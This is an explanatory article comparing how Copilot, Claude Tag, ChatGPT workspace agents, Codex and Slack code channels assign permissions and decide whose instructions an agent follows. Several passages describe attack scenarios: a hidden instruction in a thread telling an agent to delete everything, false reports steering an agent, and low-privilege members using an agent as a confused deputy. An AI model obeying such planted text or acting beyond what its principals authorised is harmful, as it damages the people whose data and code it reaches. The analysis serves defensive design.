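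A model that never followed Chloe's instructions would still act on what she reported. "Use the customer's time zone" is an instruction and "the dates are wrong for customers in other time zones" is information, but both lead to the same edit. A false report can do more damage than a command. If Chloe falsely writes that the finance team has agreed to drop the tax line from invoices, a model that accepts this claim will remove the line as though Ana wanted that.

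Let i be the instructions from people who may steer, c the context from everyone else, and P(i, c) the resulting pull request. Complete separation would mean that

P(i, c) = P(i, c′)

for any two contexts c and c′. Chloe's messages could then have no effect, and neither could her bug report, so there would be no reason to let the agent read the thread. A more useful aim is to let the context influence the work only within limits that the instructions and the surrounding software fix beforehand:

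P(i, c) ∈ A(i)

Here A(i) is the set of changes that the agent may make for those instructions.

GitHub's security documentation describes several limits of this kind, which apply however the model interprets what Chloe says. The agent can push only to a single branch, which is a separate line of changes, and it cannot merge its own work. By default, its internet access is restricted, and workflows do not run on its code until someone with write access approves them.

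A(i) is still large because it includes nearly any edit to any file on the branch. Ana's request concerned invoice dates, but GitHub's documentation describes no software that stops the agent from editing the tax calculation as well. An administrator can block changes to particular files with a ruleset, a set of restrictions on a repository, but this would also block Ana unless she had permission to bypass it.

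When someone asks for a revision in a Teams thread, Copilot takes in all the messages since the previous mention. Suppose Ana checks the plan at ten, Chloe adds a suggestion at half past, and Ana writes only "@GitHub carry on" at eleven. Copilot now has Chloe's suggestion, which Ana may not have read. Ana's mention lets the work continue, but it is not evidence that she approved everything posted since she checked the plan.

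GitHub also removes some hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing input from its own site to the agent. This protects against instructions that a human reader cannot see. Chloe's suggestion is visible, so the people who read the thread or review the code must find any mistake in it.

### One more approval

A repository can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when someone asks Copilot for a change on GitHub, their own approval does not count towards that number. If the company requires one approval and Ana made the request, Dan or another colleague has to approve the result, so at least two people take part.

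When Copilot opens a pull request from a shared Slack or Teams conversation, the author is the app, and GitHub does not attribute the pull request to a person. GitHub gives this as its reason for requiring one more approval. The likely concern is that, with no named requester whose approval GitHub can exclude, Ana could ask for a change and then give the only required approval herself. If two approvals are required, she can give at most one, so someone else must also approve the change.

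If a repository normally requires n approvals, the number for a pull request from a shared conversation is

- 0, if n = 0
- n + 1, if n is 1 or more

A repository that requires two approvals will therefore require three for Copilot's work. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires none, so Ana could merge the agent's changes there without a second person reviewing them. The additional approval also does not apply to pull requests from direct messages, because GitHub attributes those to a person.

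GitHub describes the additional approval rule for repositories that use rulesets, and people with permission to bypass a ruleset may be able to avoid it. The announcements and the documentation differ on whether administrators have to turn the rule on. In August GitHub wrote that administrators "can" require the additional approval, while the later Slack and Teams pages describe it as enabled by default. A company that depends on the rule should check the setting.

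The additional approval makes up for one missing name, but a shared session can have several people steering. Suppose k of them direct the work and all of them later approve it. The number of approvals that must come from anyone else is

max(0, n + 1 − k)

With n = 1 and two people steering the session, this is zero, because Ana and Dan could provide both approvals without anyone outside the session reviewing the code. GitHub has an optional rule requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push, but it would not help if the app pushed last, because Ana and Dan would both qualify as approvers.

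The second approval might come from Copilot rather than a person. Copilot has a code review feature, separate from the agent that writes the changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can let this feature's approval count towards the required number, although this is off by default. If it can also count as the additional approval, Ana could start the session and approve the result, Copilot could give the other approval, and the company would meet its two-approval requirement with only one person involved.

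## Claude Tag: permissions that belong to the channel

GitHub changed the name on Copilot's pull requests but still checked the permissions of whoever made the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Tag in June 2026 for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, and the product was still in public beta in December. Anyone in a Slack channel can give Claude a task by mentioning it. Under the June design, the channel alone determined what Claude could reach, regardless of the requester's own permissions.

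### One identity for each private channel

Claude has its own account in every system it uses from a channel. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), its Slack messages come from the Claude app, its pull requests come from the Claude GitHub App, and it reaches a company's data through a service account (an account for software). Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across a workspace's public channels. In the legal team's private channel, for example, it cannot read the engineers' code unless an administrator has granted that channel access. Claude also does not use what it learns in a private channel elsewhere in the workspace.

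Administrators grant access by attaching bundles, which are sets of credentials, repositories and tools. A bundle can apply to all of a company's Slack workspaces, to one workspace or to one channel. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* explains that these levels add up, so the repositories Claude can reach from a channel are

{company-wide} ∪ {workspace} ∪ {channel}

If someone attaches the payroll repository to the whole workspace, no setting in a channel's own bundle can remove it from that channel. But when the workspace and the channel each have a key for the same outside service, Claude uses the channel's key, and if the service refuses it, Claude does not try the workspace's. An administrator can therefore give one channel a read-only key even though the workspace's key allows writing.

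How far an account is Claude's own depends on how it was set up. The security company Tenable reports that, for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reuses the sign-in of the administrator who connected the service. If she used her personal login, the channel gets access to her documents, much as it would through a builder's connection. Anthropic's *Per-service connection guides* warn administrators to connect a dedicated account instead.

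### From the mention to the reply

Suppose an administrator has given the billing channel read and write access to the invoicing repository, and Ana types "@Claude fix the invoice dates". Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes the path that such a request takes:

1. Ana's mention starts a session for that thread.
2. Anthropic's servers create a sandbox, an isolated environment in which Claude reads files and runs code. The company's credentials stay outside it.
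3. When Claude needs the repository, the sandbox sends a request to Agent Proxy, the gateway between the sandbox and other systems.
4. The proxy compares the destination with the administrator's rules. If a connection for this channel covers it, the proxy fetches the credential from a separate store and attaches it. The proxy forwards requests to certain other permitted sites without a credential and blocks the rest.
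5. GitHub receives the request, with a credential that identifies the Claude GitHub App.
6. Claude posts the result in the thread. Its pull request links back to the conversation.

The model never has the key, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend. An instruction hidden in a file might still get the model to send a harmful request, and the proxy would attach the key if the request matched the rules.

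These steps don't use Ana's own GitHub account, and they would be the same if Ben or Chloe had asked. In July, Anthropic promised that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

### Direct messages and the older Claude Code in Slack

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude normally acts as the requester. It uses her Claude account and the services she has connected to it, and the usage counts against her subscription. In early versions, she was also the author of any pull request Claude opened this way. Later in July, Anthropic made the Claude GitHub App the author in direct messages too, although Claude could still reach only the repositories connected to her account. A reader therefore can't tell whose permissions Claude used from the author's name on a pull request.

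Anthropic has since added two cases in which Claude uses its own identity in direct messages. Anthropic says that in a group message, Claude has the access that administrators set for the workspace and the company. Someone without a Claude account can message Claude privately for a limited time, and Claude then has the access it would have in a new channel created by that person.

An older integration, Claude Code in Slack, acts as the requester even in a channel. It passes coding requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which works under the requester's linked account and opens pull requests in their name. Claude Tag and the older integration both respond to mentions of @Claude, so Anthropic suggests checking the author of a pull request to find out which one a workspace has.

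### Why Anthropic stopped acting as the user

Noah Zweben, who wrote Anthropic's June post, gives two reasons. First, agents now work long after the requester has logged off, scheduling their own tasks and responding to events. He writes that the length of task they can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Second, several people may direct an agent at once. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging a fault together, no one person's permissions will be right all the time.

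The second argument grew stronger in August, when Anthropic had Claude read every message in a channel to decide whether to join in unprompted. In the example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, Priya posts a hypothesis about a fault and Devon posts evidence. Claude connects the two and starts investigating, though neither has mentioned Claude. A rule that Claude must act as the requester can't be applied here, because nobody made a request.

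The first argument applies to the job that outlasts Ana's employment. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, a routine (a scheduled task) that someone sets up in a channel keeps running after the company deactivates that person's Slack account. The invoices still get corrected after Ana leaves, but nobody has agreed to take over the work, and the administrator has to remember that it exists.

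Anthropic also cites practical advantages. An administrator can revoke an identity to end Claude's access everywhere it used that identity, without searching through dozens of employees' accounts. And because the June design kept personal credentials out of channels, nobody could use Claude there to get into a colleague's private documents.

### What Chloe can do

Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. It calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work on their own and with many people.

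Chloe, a support worker, cannot open the invoicing repository on GitHub, but in the billing channel she can ask Claude which file sets the invoice date and to quote the relevant lines. The administrator also gave the channel write access, so she can ask Claude to change the code and open a pull request. Copilot would not make the change for her, because GitHub checks her account. Through Claude, she can investigate a customer's complaint without waiting for an engineer, and she can also look through the rest of the repository.

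The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats this as a confused deputy problem. Its example is a product manager who has Claude undo a software release that she couldn't undo herself. Whether the term fits depends on what the administrator intended. At Tymshare, nobody had decided that the compiler's users should be able to overwrite the billing records. If the administrator knows that Chloe is in the billing channel and wants support staff to use the code, Claude is using its permissions as planned. But if a colleague invites Chloe later without thinking about the repository, nobody has decided that she should have access to it.

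### Scoping to the least-privileged member

Anthropic suggests that administrators can prevent such surprises by limiting a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has. For the invoicing repository, with Ana, Ben and Chloe in the channel, that leaves

{read, write} ∩ {read} ∩ ∅ = ∅

Claude could then do nothing in the repository for anyone, including Ana. If Chloe weren't a member, Claude could read the code but not fix it. Claude could correct the dates only in a channel whose members all have write access, such as one for Ana and Dan.

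A channel may not have a least-privileged member. Dan might be able to write to the invoicing code but not to payroll, while Farah, in the same channel, can write to payroll but not to the invoicing code. If an administrator matched the channel's access to Dan's, Farah could change the invoicing code through Claude, and if they matched it to Farah's, Dan could change payroll. The administrator has to work out, one resource at a time, what access all the members share, and in this example they share none.

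The strict limit also protects what Claude posts. If Claude can reach only material that every member may see, its answers can't reveal anything that a member isn't allowed to know. But the company would need a separate channel for each combination of permissions, and Anthropic's other advice encourages broader access. Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back where their administrators prefer. It also recommends starting with a baseline in a few channels and reading the audit trail before extending access. An administrator can follow that recommendation and still give a channel far more access than its least-privileged member has.

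The limit also has to stay right as people join the channel. Suppose Ana and Dan have a private channel with read and write access to the invoicing code, which both are allowed to read and edit. Ana later invites Chloe to answer a question about a customer. The bundle does not change, so Chloe can now have Claude edit the code. As Tenable points out, she can also read the earlier messages, including any code Claude quoted. To follow the least-privileged rule, the administrator would have to notice the invitation and remove the repository, which would end Ana and Dan's work with Claude there.

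A role change on GitHub causes the same problem. If a manager lowers Ana's role from Write to Read but she stays in the channel, she can still have Claude change the code.

In a public channel, anyone who joins gets the channel's access. Anthropic warns administrators about this and recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as beginning with "inc-" for incidents. If Claude is already in a channel, anyone who can rename the channel can then give it the bundle by making its name match the pattern.

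Claude Tag restricts Claude when a Slack guest joins a channel, but not when Chloe joins as an ordinary member. By default, Claude stops answering in a channel that includes a guest. Under the "Channel only" setting, it keeps answering but loses the access inherited from the workspace and the company. The next message from a full member then restarts any running conversation with the reduced access. Bundles attached directly to the channel still apply, and the guest can have Claude use them.

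On the Enterprise plan, the administrator could instead stop Chloe from giving Claude instructions by restricting Claude to people with certain roles. In a thread that someone else started, her replies would then reach Claude with a label showing that she may not use it, and Claude would read them only as context. This separates instructions from context more clearly than anything in GitHub's documentation for Copilot. But the restriction covers the whole workspace, because Claude Tag has no list of who may use it in a single channel. To keep Chloe away from the invoicing code, the company would have to bar her from Claude in every channel, including the one where she looks up customers' orders.

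### The case for acting as the requester

PromptQL and Keycard both publicly defend having agents act as the requester, and both sell products built on that approach. PromptQL offers an AI workspace that teams can use through Slack, and Keycard provides a service that issues agents with tokens for particular users.

PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* argues that membership of a channel determines who takes part in a conversation and should not determine who can use a repository. Chloe's company has already decided on GitHub that she may not read the code. A bundle for the channel is a second set of permissions that someone must keep up to date by hand. If the agent uses the requester's permissions, nobody has to change the agent when someone changes role or leaves. The whole channel also doesn't have to be limited to what its least-privileged member may do. In the same thread, the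 agent can write code for Ana, read it for Ben and refuse Chloe.

PromptQL also answers both of Anthropic's arguments. A scheduled job still has an author, so the software can use that person's identity for each run. When several people take part, the agent can use the permissions of whoever is directing it and switch when somebody else takes over.

Girouard makes the security argument in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, written for Keycard. She assumes that a model will sometimes mistake a planted message for an instruction. The sample agent she describes reads up to 200 earlier messages from a thread, any of which might be hostile. Suppose someone hides an instruction there to retrieve everything and delete it, and the agent obeys it when Ben later asks a question. The agent could delete the code if it had the billing channel's identity, but not if it had a token limited to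 Ben's access.

This works when the requester has less access than the channel. But suppose the channel can reach only the invoicing repository, while Ana can write to twenty repositories. An agent with all of Ana's access could then do more damage after her question than Claude could with the channel's access. Tokens limited to one resource, like those in Girouard's design, would reduce the danger, but the protection would then come from the narrow grant as much as from the token being issued in Ana's name.

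Her recommendation is also more moderate than PromptQL's. She wants agents to use the requester's authority for requests and their own for scheduled work. She thinks an agent that offers everyone in a channel the same capability, as she says Claude Tag does, should usually act under its own identity. Acting as the requester takes more work to run, because each person has to authorise each service. In a channel of 40 people who use five services, that could mean 200 grants to manage.

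### Where each side's reply is strongest

Anthropic's best reply is that even an agent acting as Ana posts its answer where Chloe can see it. Girouard has not built a complete check that everyone in a channel may see an answer, and she has not seen another vendor demonstrate one while people join and leave. If every member is entitled to everything in the channel's bundle, the agent doesn't need that check before posting.

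Anthropic can also argue that the requester is sometimes absent. Running a weekend job under Ana's identity doesn't settle what should happen to the job when she leaves. And PromptQL's rule about the person driving doesn't determine whose permissions to use when Claude starts work from Priya's and Devon's messages.

PromptQL's best reply is that few channels will have a bundle of permissions that suits every member for long. Administrators would have to keep up with every invitation and role change, whereas GitHub already applies a change to Ana's role the next time she uses it. Chloe could also ask Claude for any code the channel's permissions cover, as often as she likes, while an agent acting as the requester would show her code only if someone with access asked for it in front of her.

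The outcome depends mostly on how much the members' permissions differ. For a dashboard that the whole company may read, using the channel's identity saves a lot of setup and reveals nothing new. For a repository that Ana can change and Chloe can't see, it overrides the company's decision to give them different access.

### Personal connectors in channels

Claude can now use a requester's permissions in a channel, in addition to the channel's own. When someone makes a request there, Claude can use her personal connectors (the links to other services on her Claude account). Anthropic announced the change on 24 September 2026, according to *Claude Tag*, an independent reference page about the product.

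Suppose Ana asks Claude to compare the merged code with a plan in her Google Drive. Claude reads the repository through the channel's access and asks, in a prompt that only she can see, whether it may use her connectors. If she agrees, it reads the plan with her permissions, and Anthropic records that work under her name. Other people cannot use her connectors, even by replying in the same thread. Claude treats what they write about her task as information, but this safeguard depends on the model behaving as designed. Scheduled work and anything Claude starts by itself use only the channel's access. This is close to the division Girouard recommends.

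What Claude can reach for a request is now

{the channel's access} ∪ {the requester's connectors}

Anthropic's July promise that it doesn't matter who asks therefore no longer holds. But the new access only adds to the old, so Chloe can still have Claude read the invoicing code, whatever her own connectors allow.

Ana can choose to review every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, Claude posts directly unless an automatic check finds something that looks sensitive, such as salaries or medical information. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee". It does not compare what each person in the channel has access to, so if the plan mentions something Chloe shouldn't know, Ana has to remember that Chloe is in the channel.

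### The combined check and one-off approvals

In June Anthropic announced plans for a check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's bundle and the requester's own permissions allowed it. This is the intersection rule, and under it Chloe could no longer use the billing channel to have Claude read or change the code. GitHub already applies a rule like this to Copilot's code changes. Anthropic also planned one-off approvals that would let a user permit a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's permissions.

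The combined check does not appear to have shipped. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still described behaviour that the check would prevent: if a channel's connector can open a document that a user's own account can't, Claude can read and summarise it for that user in the channel.

Anthropic also hasn't clearly delivered the one-off approvals. When Ana lets Claude use her connectors for one request, she lends it access she already has, and the channel's identity gains no new permissions. Anthropic's page on restricting access mentions tool and permission requests that guests cannot approve, but it doesn't describe a credential that lasts for a single action.

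The combined check would bring back some of the work that agent identity avoids. Girouard explains that Slack can prove a message came from Ana but doesn't supply a credential that GitHub can verify. Somebody has to link each Slack user to the right account in every other system, and a wrong link would give one person another person's access.

Scheduled work would also need its own rule. Routines run with the channel's access, and a member can set one up to run once. If Anthropic applied the check only to direct requests, Chloe could avoid it by scheduling the code change for a minute later. Checking the permissions of whoever created the routine would stop her, but Anthropic would then have to decide what happens to Ana's routines when she leaves.

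One-off approvals raise the question of who may give them. At a Keycard staff meeting, a colleague of Girouard's approved an agent's request to delete an entry in Linear, a task-tracking tool. Keycard's software checked whether the colleague had permission to delete the entry himself, found that he didn't, and refused the request. Without such a check, Chloe could ask Claude for a sensitive change and then approve it herself.

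Neither feature would limit who reads the result. Ana could pass the combined check, approve the action and have Claude post the code in a thread that Chloe is following.

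## ChatGPT workspace agents in Slack: acting through a builder's connection

An employee who builds a ChatGPT workspace agent can decide much of what it can reach, whereas an administrator decides what Claude Tag can reach from a channel. OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 so that a team could build an agent once and share it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new issue. To file the ticket, the agent has to sign in to the ticketing system with somebody's account.

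### Two ways to sign in

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists two sign-in methods, and the builder chooses one for each app. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, so the agent acts as the requester. With an "agent-owned account", everyone who runs the agent uses a builder's connection.

In Slack, every app that a workspace agent uses must have a shared connection. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who starts one. Copilot avoids this problem by having people link their GitHub accounts beforehand, but workspace agents have no equivalent step. If Ana's agent uses each person's own accounts in ChatGPT, she has to switch all of its apps to shared connections before it can work in a channel.

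The name "agent-owned" is misleading, because the account may belong to a person. Ana can connect a service account that the company created for the agent, or she can connect her own account.

### Ana builds an agent and Chloe uses it

Suppose Ana builds an agent called Billing Helper for the support channel. She connects her GitHub account so the agent can explain how the invoicing code works, and her work email so it can write to customers. Her GitHub account also gives access to the payroll code, and her mailbox contains a discussion of salaries.

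Chloe asks which file sets the invoice date. The agent reads the code through Ana's account and answers. Ana intended this, although Chloe could not have opened the repository herself. Chloe can then ask how payroll calculates bonuses, or what Ana's manager emailed Ana last week. GitHub and the email service would allow both requests because Ana may read the material. Ana can instruct the agent to discuss only billing, but the model might not follow that instruction every time. If the agent answers either question, it becomes a confused deputy, using Ana's access for a request she did not intend to allow.

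If Chloe has the agent email a customer, the message comes from Ana's address. This is impersonation, and the customer cannot tell from the address that Chloe asked for the message.

OpenAI warns that people who use an agent with its builder's credentials may be able to "access data or perform actions through those connections as the creator". What Chloe can have the agent do is

{what Ana may do} ∩ {what the connection covers} ∩ {actions administrators enabled} ∩ {requests the builder allows}

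Chloe's own permissions do not appear anywhere in this calculation.

She may not have to mention the agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, a builder can have an agent respond to all relevant messages in a channel or only when someone mentions it. Since May, the agent may also answer relevant follow-ups in a thread after the first mention. If Ana lets the agent respond to all relevant messages, anyone who can post in the channel can start work under her account, perhaps by accident.

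### Using a service account

OpenAI advises builders to use a service account when possible and to give it only the access the agent needs. For Billing Helper, the company could create an account that can read the invoicing repository and use a mailbox for billing questions. Chloe could no longer reach the payroll code or Ana's email, and customers would get replies from the billing address. The account would also keep the same access if Ana changed jobs or left.

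She could still read the invoicing code through the agent, so the company has to decide whether everyone in the channel should have that access, as it would with Claude Tag.

OpenAI suggests that builders who use a personal account anyway limit what the connection can do and keep the agent in a trusted channel that contains only company employees. But Chloe is an employee, so she could still read Ana's mailbox through an agent in such a channel.

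Neither kind of account identifies the requester to the connected service. GitHub receives a request from Ana or from the service account, and an overseer would have to look in OpenAI's compliance logs to find the run that produced it.

### Who can approve a write action

By default, a workspace agent must ask for approval before it takes a write action, such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Depending on the app, the builder can change this setting to "Never ask" or choose a custom rule for particular actions. A builder might turn approvals off for an agent that runs on a schedule at night, when there may be nobody to ask.

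The default does not cover reading, so Chloe's questions about Ana's mailbox would not trigger it, even if the agent quoted the emails in its answer.

OpenAI does not specify who may approve a write action in a Slack run. Its security overview refers to "human approval" and its help article explains the settings, but neither requires the approver to hold the permission the agent is about to use.

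The answer matters a good deal. Suppose Chloe asks Billing Helper to tell a customer that the company will refund an invoice, and the agent drafts an email from Ana's account:

- If the requester can approve it, Chloe can catch a mistake in the draft, but nobody checks whether she may promise a refund in Ana's name.
- If anyone in the channel can approve it, Ben could do so, although he has no more right to use Ana's mailbox than Chloe has.
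- If only the owner of the account can approve it, Ana gets to check what goes out under her name. The agent then has to wait whenever she is away.

OpenAI would also struggle to check Chloe's own permissions. Keycard's software could refuse an employee's approval because it could check what he was allowed to do in Linear. A workspace agent in Slack has only the shared connection, with no sign-in from Chloe that would let it check what she may change in GitHub.

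Until OpenAI documents a rule, a company would be wise to treat an approval in Slack as evidence that somebody wanted the action, not that they had the authority to order it. An administrator could test this by asking someone without the relevant permission to try to approve a harmless action. For anything serious, it is safer to leave the permission out of the connection.

### What constraints cover

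Builders can also add constraints, which limit the requests an agent may send to an app. A builder describes the restriction in plain language, and the software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. For example, a constraint might let the agent send email only to addresses at a particular domain, or let it read only one Google Doc. Administrators can set similar limits for the whole company.

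A constraint does not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email that contains it. Let R be the set of permitted requests and d(r) the data that request r returns. The agent can then obtain

D(R) = ⋃ d(r), for all r in R

Blocking one request doesn't protect data that another permitted request would return. If Ana blocks searches for "salary", Chloe can still ask for last week's messages from Ana's manager and get the same email. The limit to a single Google Doc is much stronger, because the agent may read only that document.

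Constraints on writing have a similar gap. If Ana allows email only to company addresses, Chloe cannot use the agent to email payroll data to an outsider, but she can still read the data in the agent's Slack reply and copy it into her own email. The constraint would also stop Billing Helper from emailing customers, which was half of its job.

### Publishing, editing and memory

Administrators can control by role who may run agents, build them and publish them to the company's directory. A separate permission controls who may publish agents with agent-owned connections. It covers both service accounts and personal accounts, so an administrator who grants it to let Ana publish an agent with a service account also lets her publish one that uses her own mailbox.

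The roles for running agents apply in ChatGPT, and Slack is a separate way to reach an agent. OpenAI says that people in organisations on Enterprise Grid, Slack's plan for companies with several workspaces, can invoke any agent added to a workspace they belong to. A builder who thinks an agent belongs to one small team should check who else can reach it.

OpenAI's help article did not mention shared editing in June, but by November owners could invite colleagues to change an agent and publish new versions. While the agent is deployed to Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps. If Ana makes Dan an editor of Billing Helper, he can't connect it to another service, but he can change its instructions and therefore what it does with her mailbox. For example, he could have it check her recent email before every answer.

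Owners can also give edit access to a group. Anyone who later joins the group gets the same access, so an administrator who adds someone may be letting that person edit the instructions for an agent that uses Ana's account. Ana can see who currently has access and remove the group, but she has to remember to check.

An agent keeps separate memories for each person who uses it in ChatGPT and for each Slack channel where its builder deploys it, and it does not carry memories between ChatGPT and Slack. What people tell Billing Helper in the finance channel should therefore stay out of its memory in the support channel. But the agent has the same connections in every channel, so if it can read Ana's mailbox in one, it can do so in another.

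### @ChatGPT

The main rule for workspace agents in Slack, that they must use shared connections, has not changed since April and was still in the help article in late November. However, OpenAI has introduced another assistant with a different arrangement, @ChatGPT for Slack and Teams, which its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced on 29 September.

@ChatGPT runs through a service account, and administrators set up its connections to company tools, much as they do for Claude Tag. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, it can also request access to apps connected to the requester's own account. In Slack, the requester may be able to approve this for seven days by selecting "Allow for a week". When several people are taking part, @ChatGPT may still prompt her to confirm that a task is for her. Her approval does not let anyone else use her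 apps.

As with Claude Tag's personal connectors, everyone in the channel can still read the reply. @ChatGPT does not respond to Slack guests or work in Slack Connect channels, which several companies can share.

This design offers a way around the sign-in problem that OpenAI described in April. If the requester takes too long to approve access, the request expires, and she can mention @ChatGPT again. OpenAI has not replaced workspace agents with this design, and its *Connected apps*, an index of help articles, still listed both products in late November.

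### Codex in Slack

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has its own Slack app. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack* told users to connect a GitHub account and set up at least one environment, which is a saved configuration for the remote machine where Codex works. The environment includes a list of repositories. When someone mentions @Codex in a channel, it looks through the environments that person can access and chooses the best match.

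Codex therefore acts as the requester, as Copilot did at first. If Chloe has no suitable environment or repository, Codex replies with instructions for fixing the problem instead of starting the task. OpenAI does not specify whose name appears on a pull request that begins in Slack.

| | Workspace agent in Slack | @ChatGPT in Slack | Codex in Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions in use | Those of the builder's connection | Those of the company's connections, plus the requester's own apps if she approves | The requester's |
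| Can Chloe read the invoicing code? | Yes, if the connection can | Yes, if the company's connection can | No, unless someone gives her access |

The answer for Codex may depend on how a company shares environments. Since September, authorised members of ChatGPT Enterprise have been able to share them with colleagues. OpenAI limits the use of shared environments to members with "the required access", but does not say whether this includes the member's own access to each repository on GitHub. Dan should find out before he shares an environment for the invoicing code with Chloe.

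@ChatGPT can also write code. The app's Slack directory listing, *ChatGPT*, describes teammates discussing a technical decision and having @ChatGPT implement the solution in a cloud environment. The listing does not identify whose environment that is.

Codex can reveal code to the rest of the channel even though it acts as the requester. By default, its reply can include information from the environment it used, and if a request is ambiguous, it uses the requester's most recent environment. Suppose Ana spends the morning using Codex on payroll code, then types "@Codex why are these totals wrong?" in the support channel. Codex might choose the payroll environment and explain to everyone in the channel, including Chloe, how the company calculates bonuses. Ana can reduce this risk by naming the repository in her request. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can also turn off answers in Slack,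 so that Codex posts only a link to the task.

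## Slack's code channels: the platform controls who sees, the agent's maker controls who directs

Copilot and Claude Tag can move a long task from the thread where it began into a separate code channel. Slack launched code channels in August 2026 with a few partners. In November it opened the programming interface to all developers, after more than 150 customers and partners had asked to use it for their own agents. Slack's help page listed twelve supported agents that month, and companies can now also connect agents written by their own engineers. Slack controls who can enter and read a code channel, while each agent's maker decides whose messages the agent follows.

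### An ordinary channel for one task

Suppose Ana mentions an agent in the public billing channel, and the job needs more than a quick reply. According to Slack's developer guide *Agent design*, the agent can open a code channel from her message, and Slack then invites her automatically. The agent posts its plan, code changes and progress there, and colleagues can comment or ask for something different. At the end, it posts a short summary in the original thread and archives the channel. Steigman and Bowman reported at the launch that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day.

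Agents sometimes start work without being asked. In an example from Slack's November announcement, a monitoring agent picks up an alert at two in the morning, opens a code channel and starts on a fix. The engineer on call wakes up, sees that the agent is looking at the wrong service and redirects it.

In its governance paper of December 2026, Slack explains that it creates and stores a code channel like any other channel. A few extra properties record which agent is working there, who started the session and whether it is still running. The agent can also publish links to the repository and the pull request above the message box. Other members can't edit these links, so Chloe could not replace the one to the pull request.

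A code channel is public or private to match the channel it comes from, unless the agent or a person chooses otherwise. According to Slack's help page, anyone can join a public code channel, while members of the original conversation can join a private one. Members of a code channel can add other people and other agents. Nobody can open a code channel from a channel shared with another company.

### What Slack decides and what it leaves to the maker

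| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which agents may work in Slack | The company's administrators, if they require approval |
| Who may read a code channel | Slack, from the channel's privacy setting and its list of members |
| Whose messages reach the agent | Slack, which delivers every member's messages |
| Whose messages the agent follows | The agent's maker |
| What the agent may change in the repository | The code-hosting service, from the credentials that the maker has the agent use |

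Administrators' control over agents depends on whether app approval is turned on. The governance paper describes administrators installing and approving each agent, but according to Slack's help page on agents, members can install them by default. A company that has never turned on app approval may have agents in its code channels that no administrator has reviewed.

Slack adds no permission layer between a member and the agent, so only the maker's software can treat Chloe's message differently from Ana's. In August Slack told developers that people without access to the development environment could still comment on the work and help guide decisions, while the agent and authorised colleagues would handle anything that needed further credentials. This division is sensible, but Slack leaves it to the maker to determine which colleagues are authorised.

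### Slack's reasons

Slack considered building a new type of conversation for agents but decided against it because companies already have tools that retain, export and search channel messages, and Slack would have had to extend them all. This is a good reason to use an ordinary channel, but it doesn't explain why every member should be able to instruct the agent. Slack already attaches the agent's name to the channel. It could also attach a list of the people who may instruct the agent, and it wouldn't have to change how it stores messages.

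Its argument about permissions is stronger. Slack has no record of whether Ana may merge code into the main branch, and a second set of permissions inside Slack would give administrators more to keep up to date.

Even an accurate list would solve only part of the problem. If Slack blocked messages sent by people not on the list, the agent would never receive Chloe's report that invoices carry the wrong date. If Slack delivered her messages with a label, the agent's maker would still have to write software that used the label. So the maker has to be involved either way. The drawback is that a company using five agents may have to look up and test five different rules on who can direct them.

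Slack overstates what an agent can do, though, when it says of the right to merge, "The agent knows and controls that." An agent with its own GitHub account can check what that account may do, but it can't check whether Ben or Chloe may change the code unless its maker has linked their Slack accounts to their GitHub accounts and built a permission check.

### When membership is the only check

Building an agent without such a check is easy. In a guide for developers, OpenAI describes a Slack bot that starts when someone tags it and continues the same session when teammates follow up. The bot identifies the session by its channel and thread and needs no Slack tokens from individual users. This design is a reasonable starting point for a bot that answers general questions.

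Suppose Dan builds the company's own coding agent this way. He gives it an account that can write to the invoicing repository and adds no check of his own. The company has 600 full members in Slack, nine of whom have write access to the repository. If the agent opens a public code channel, any of the 600 can join and have it change the code. With a check on each sender, the people who can do so are

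{600 people who can join} ∩ {9 people with write access} = {9 people}

Making the channel private reduces the number but creates another problem. Ben, who has only read access to the repository, cannot give Chloe access to it on GitHub. But he can add her to the code channel, and Dan's agent will then make changes for her. Ben probably thinks he is only letting her follow the discussion. Slack's audit log will record that she joined, but not each action the agent then takes.

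Slack's November announcement makes Dan's mistake more likely. In it, Slack tells developers that an agent inherits the permissions of its channel and that "There's no separate access model for you to build". This is true of reading and posting in Slack, but a channel has no permissions in a GitHub repository for the agent to inherit. The December paper is the better guide because it lists the maker's own authorisation rules among the things that determine whether an agent acts on a message.

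Dan could add a check that runs outside the model:

1. Slack delivers a message with the sender's Slack ID.
2. Dan's software looks up the GitHub account that belongs to that person. A setup guide from PromptQL recommends that someone with no match should get no access, not a default level.
3. The software asks GitHub what that account may do in the repository.
4. If the account has write access, the software passes the message to the model as an instruction. Otherwise it passes the message as context.

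Copilot's own write-access check works on the same principle, and CNOE (2026), an open-source project, specifies a similar check for its agent platform. Administrators can open several agents, tools and document collections to a Slack channel, but each user must also pass checks on their relationship to the team, the channel and the resource. So adding Chloe to the channel would not be enough to let her use the agent.

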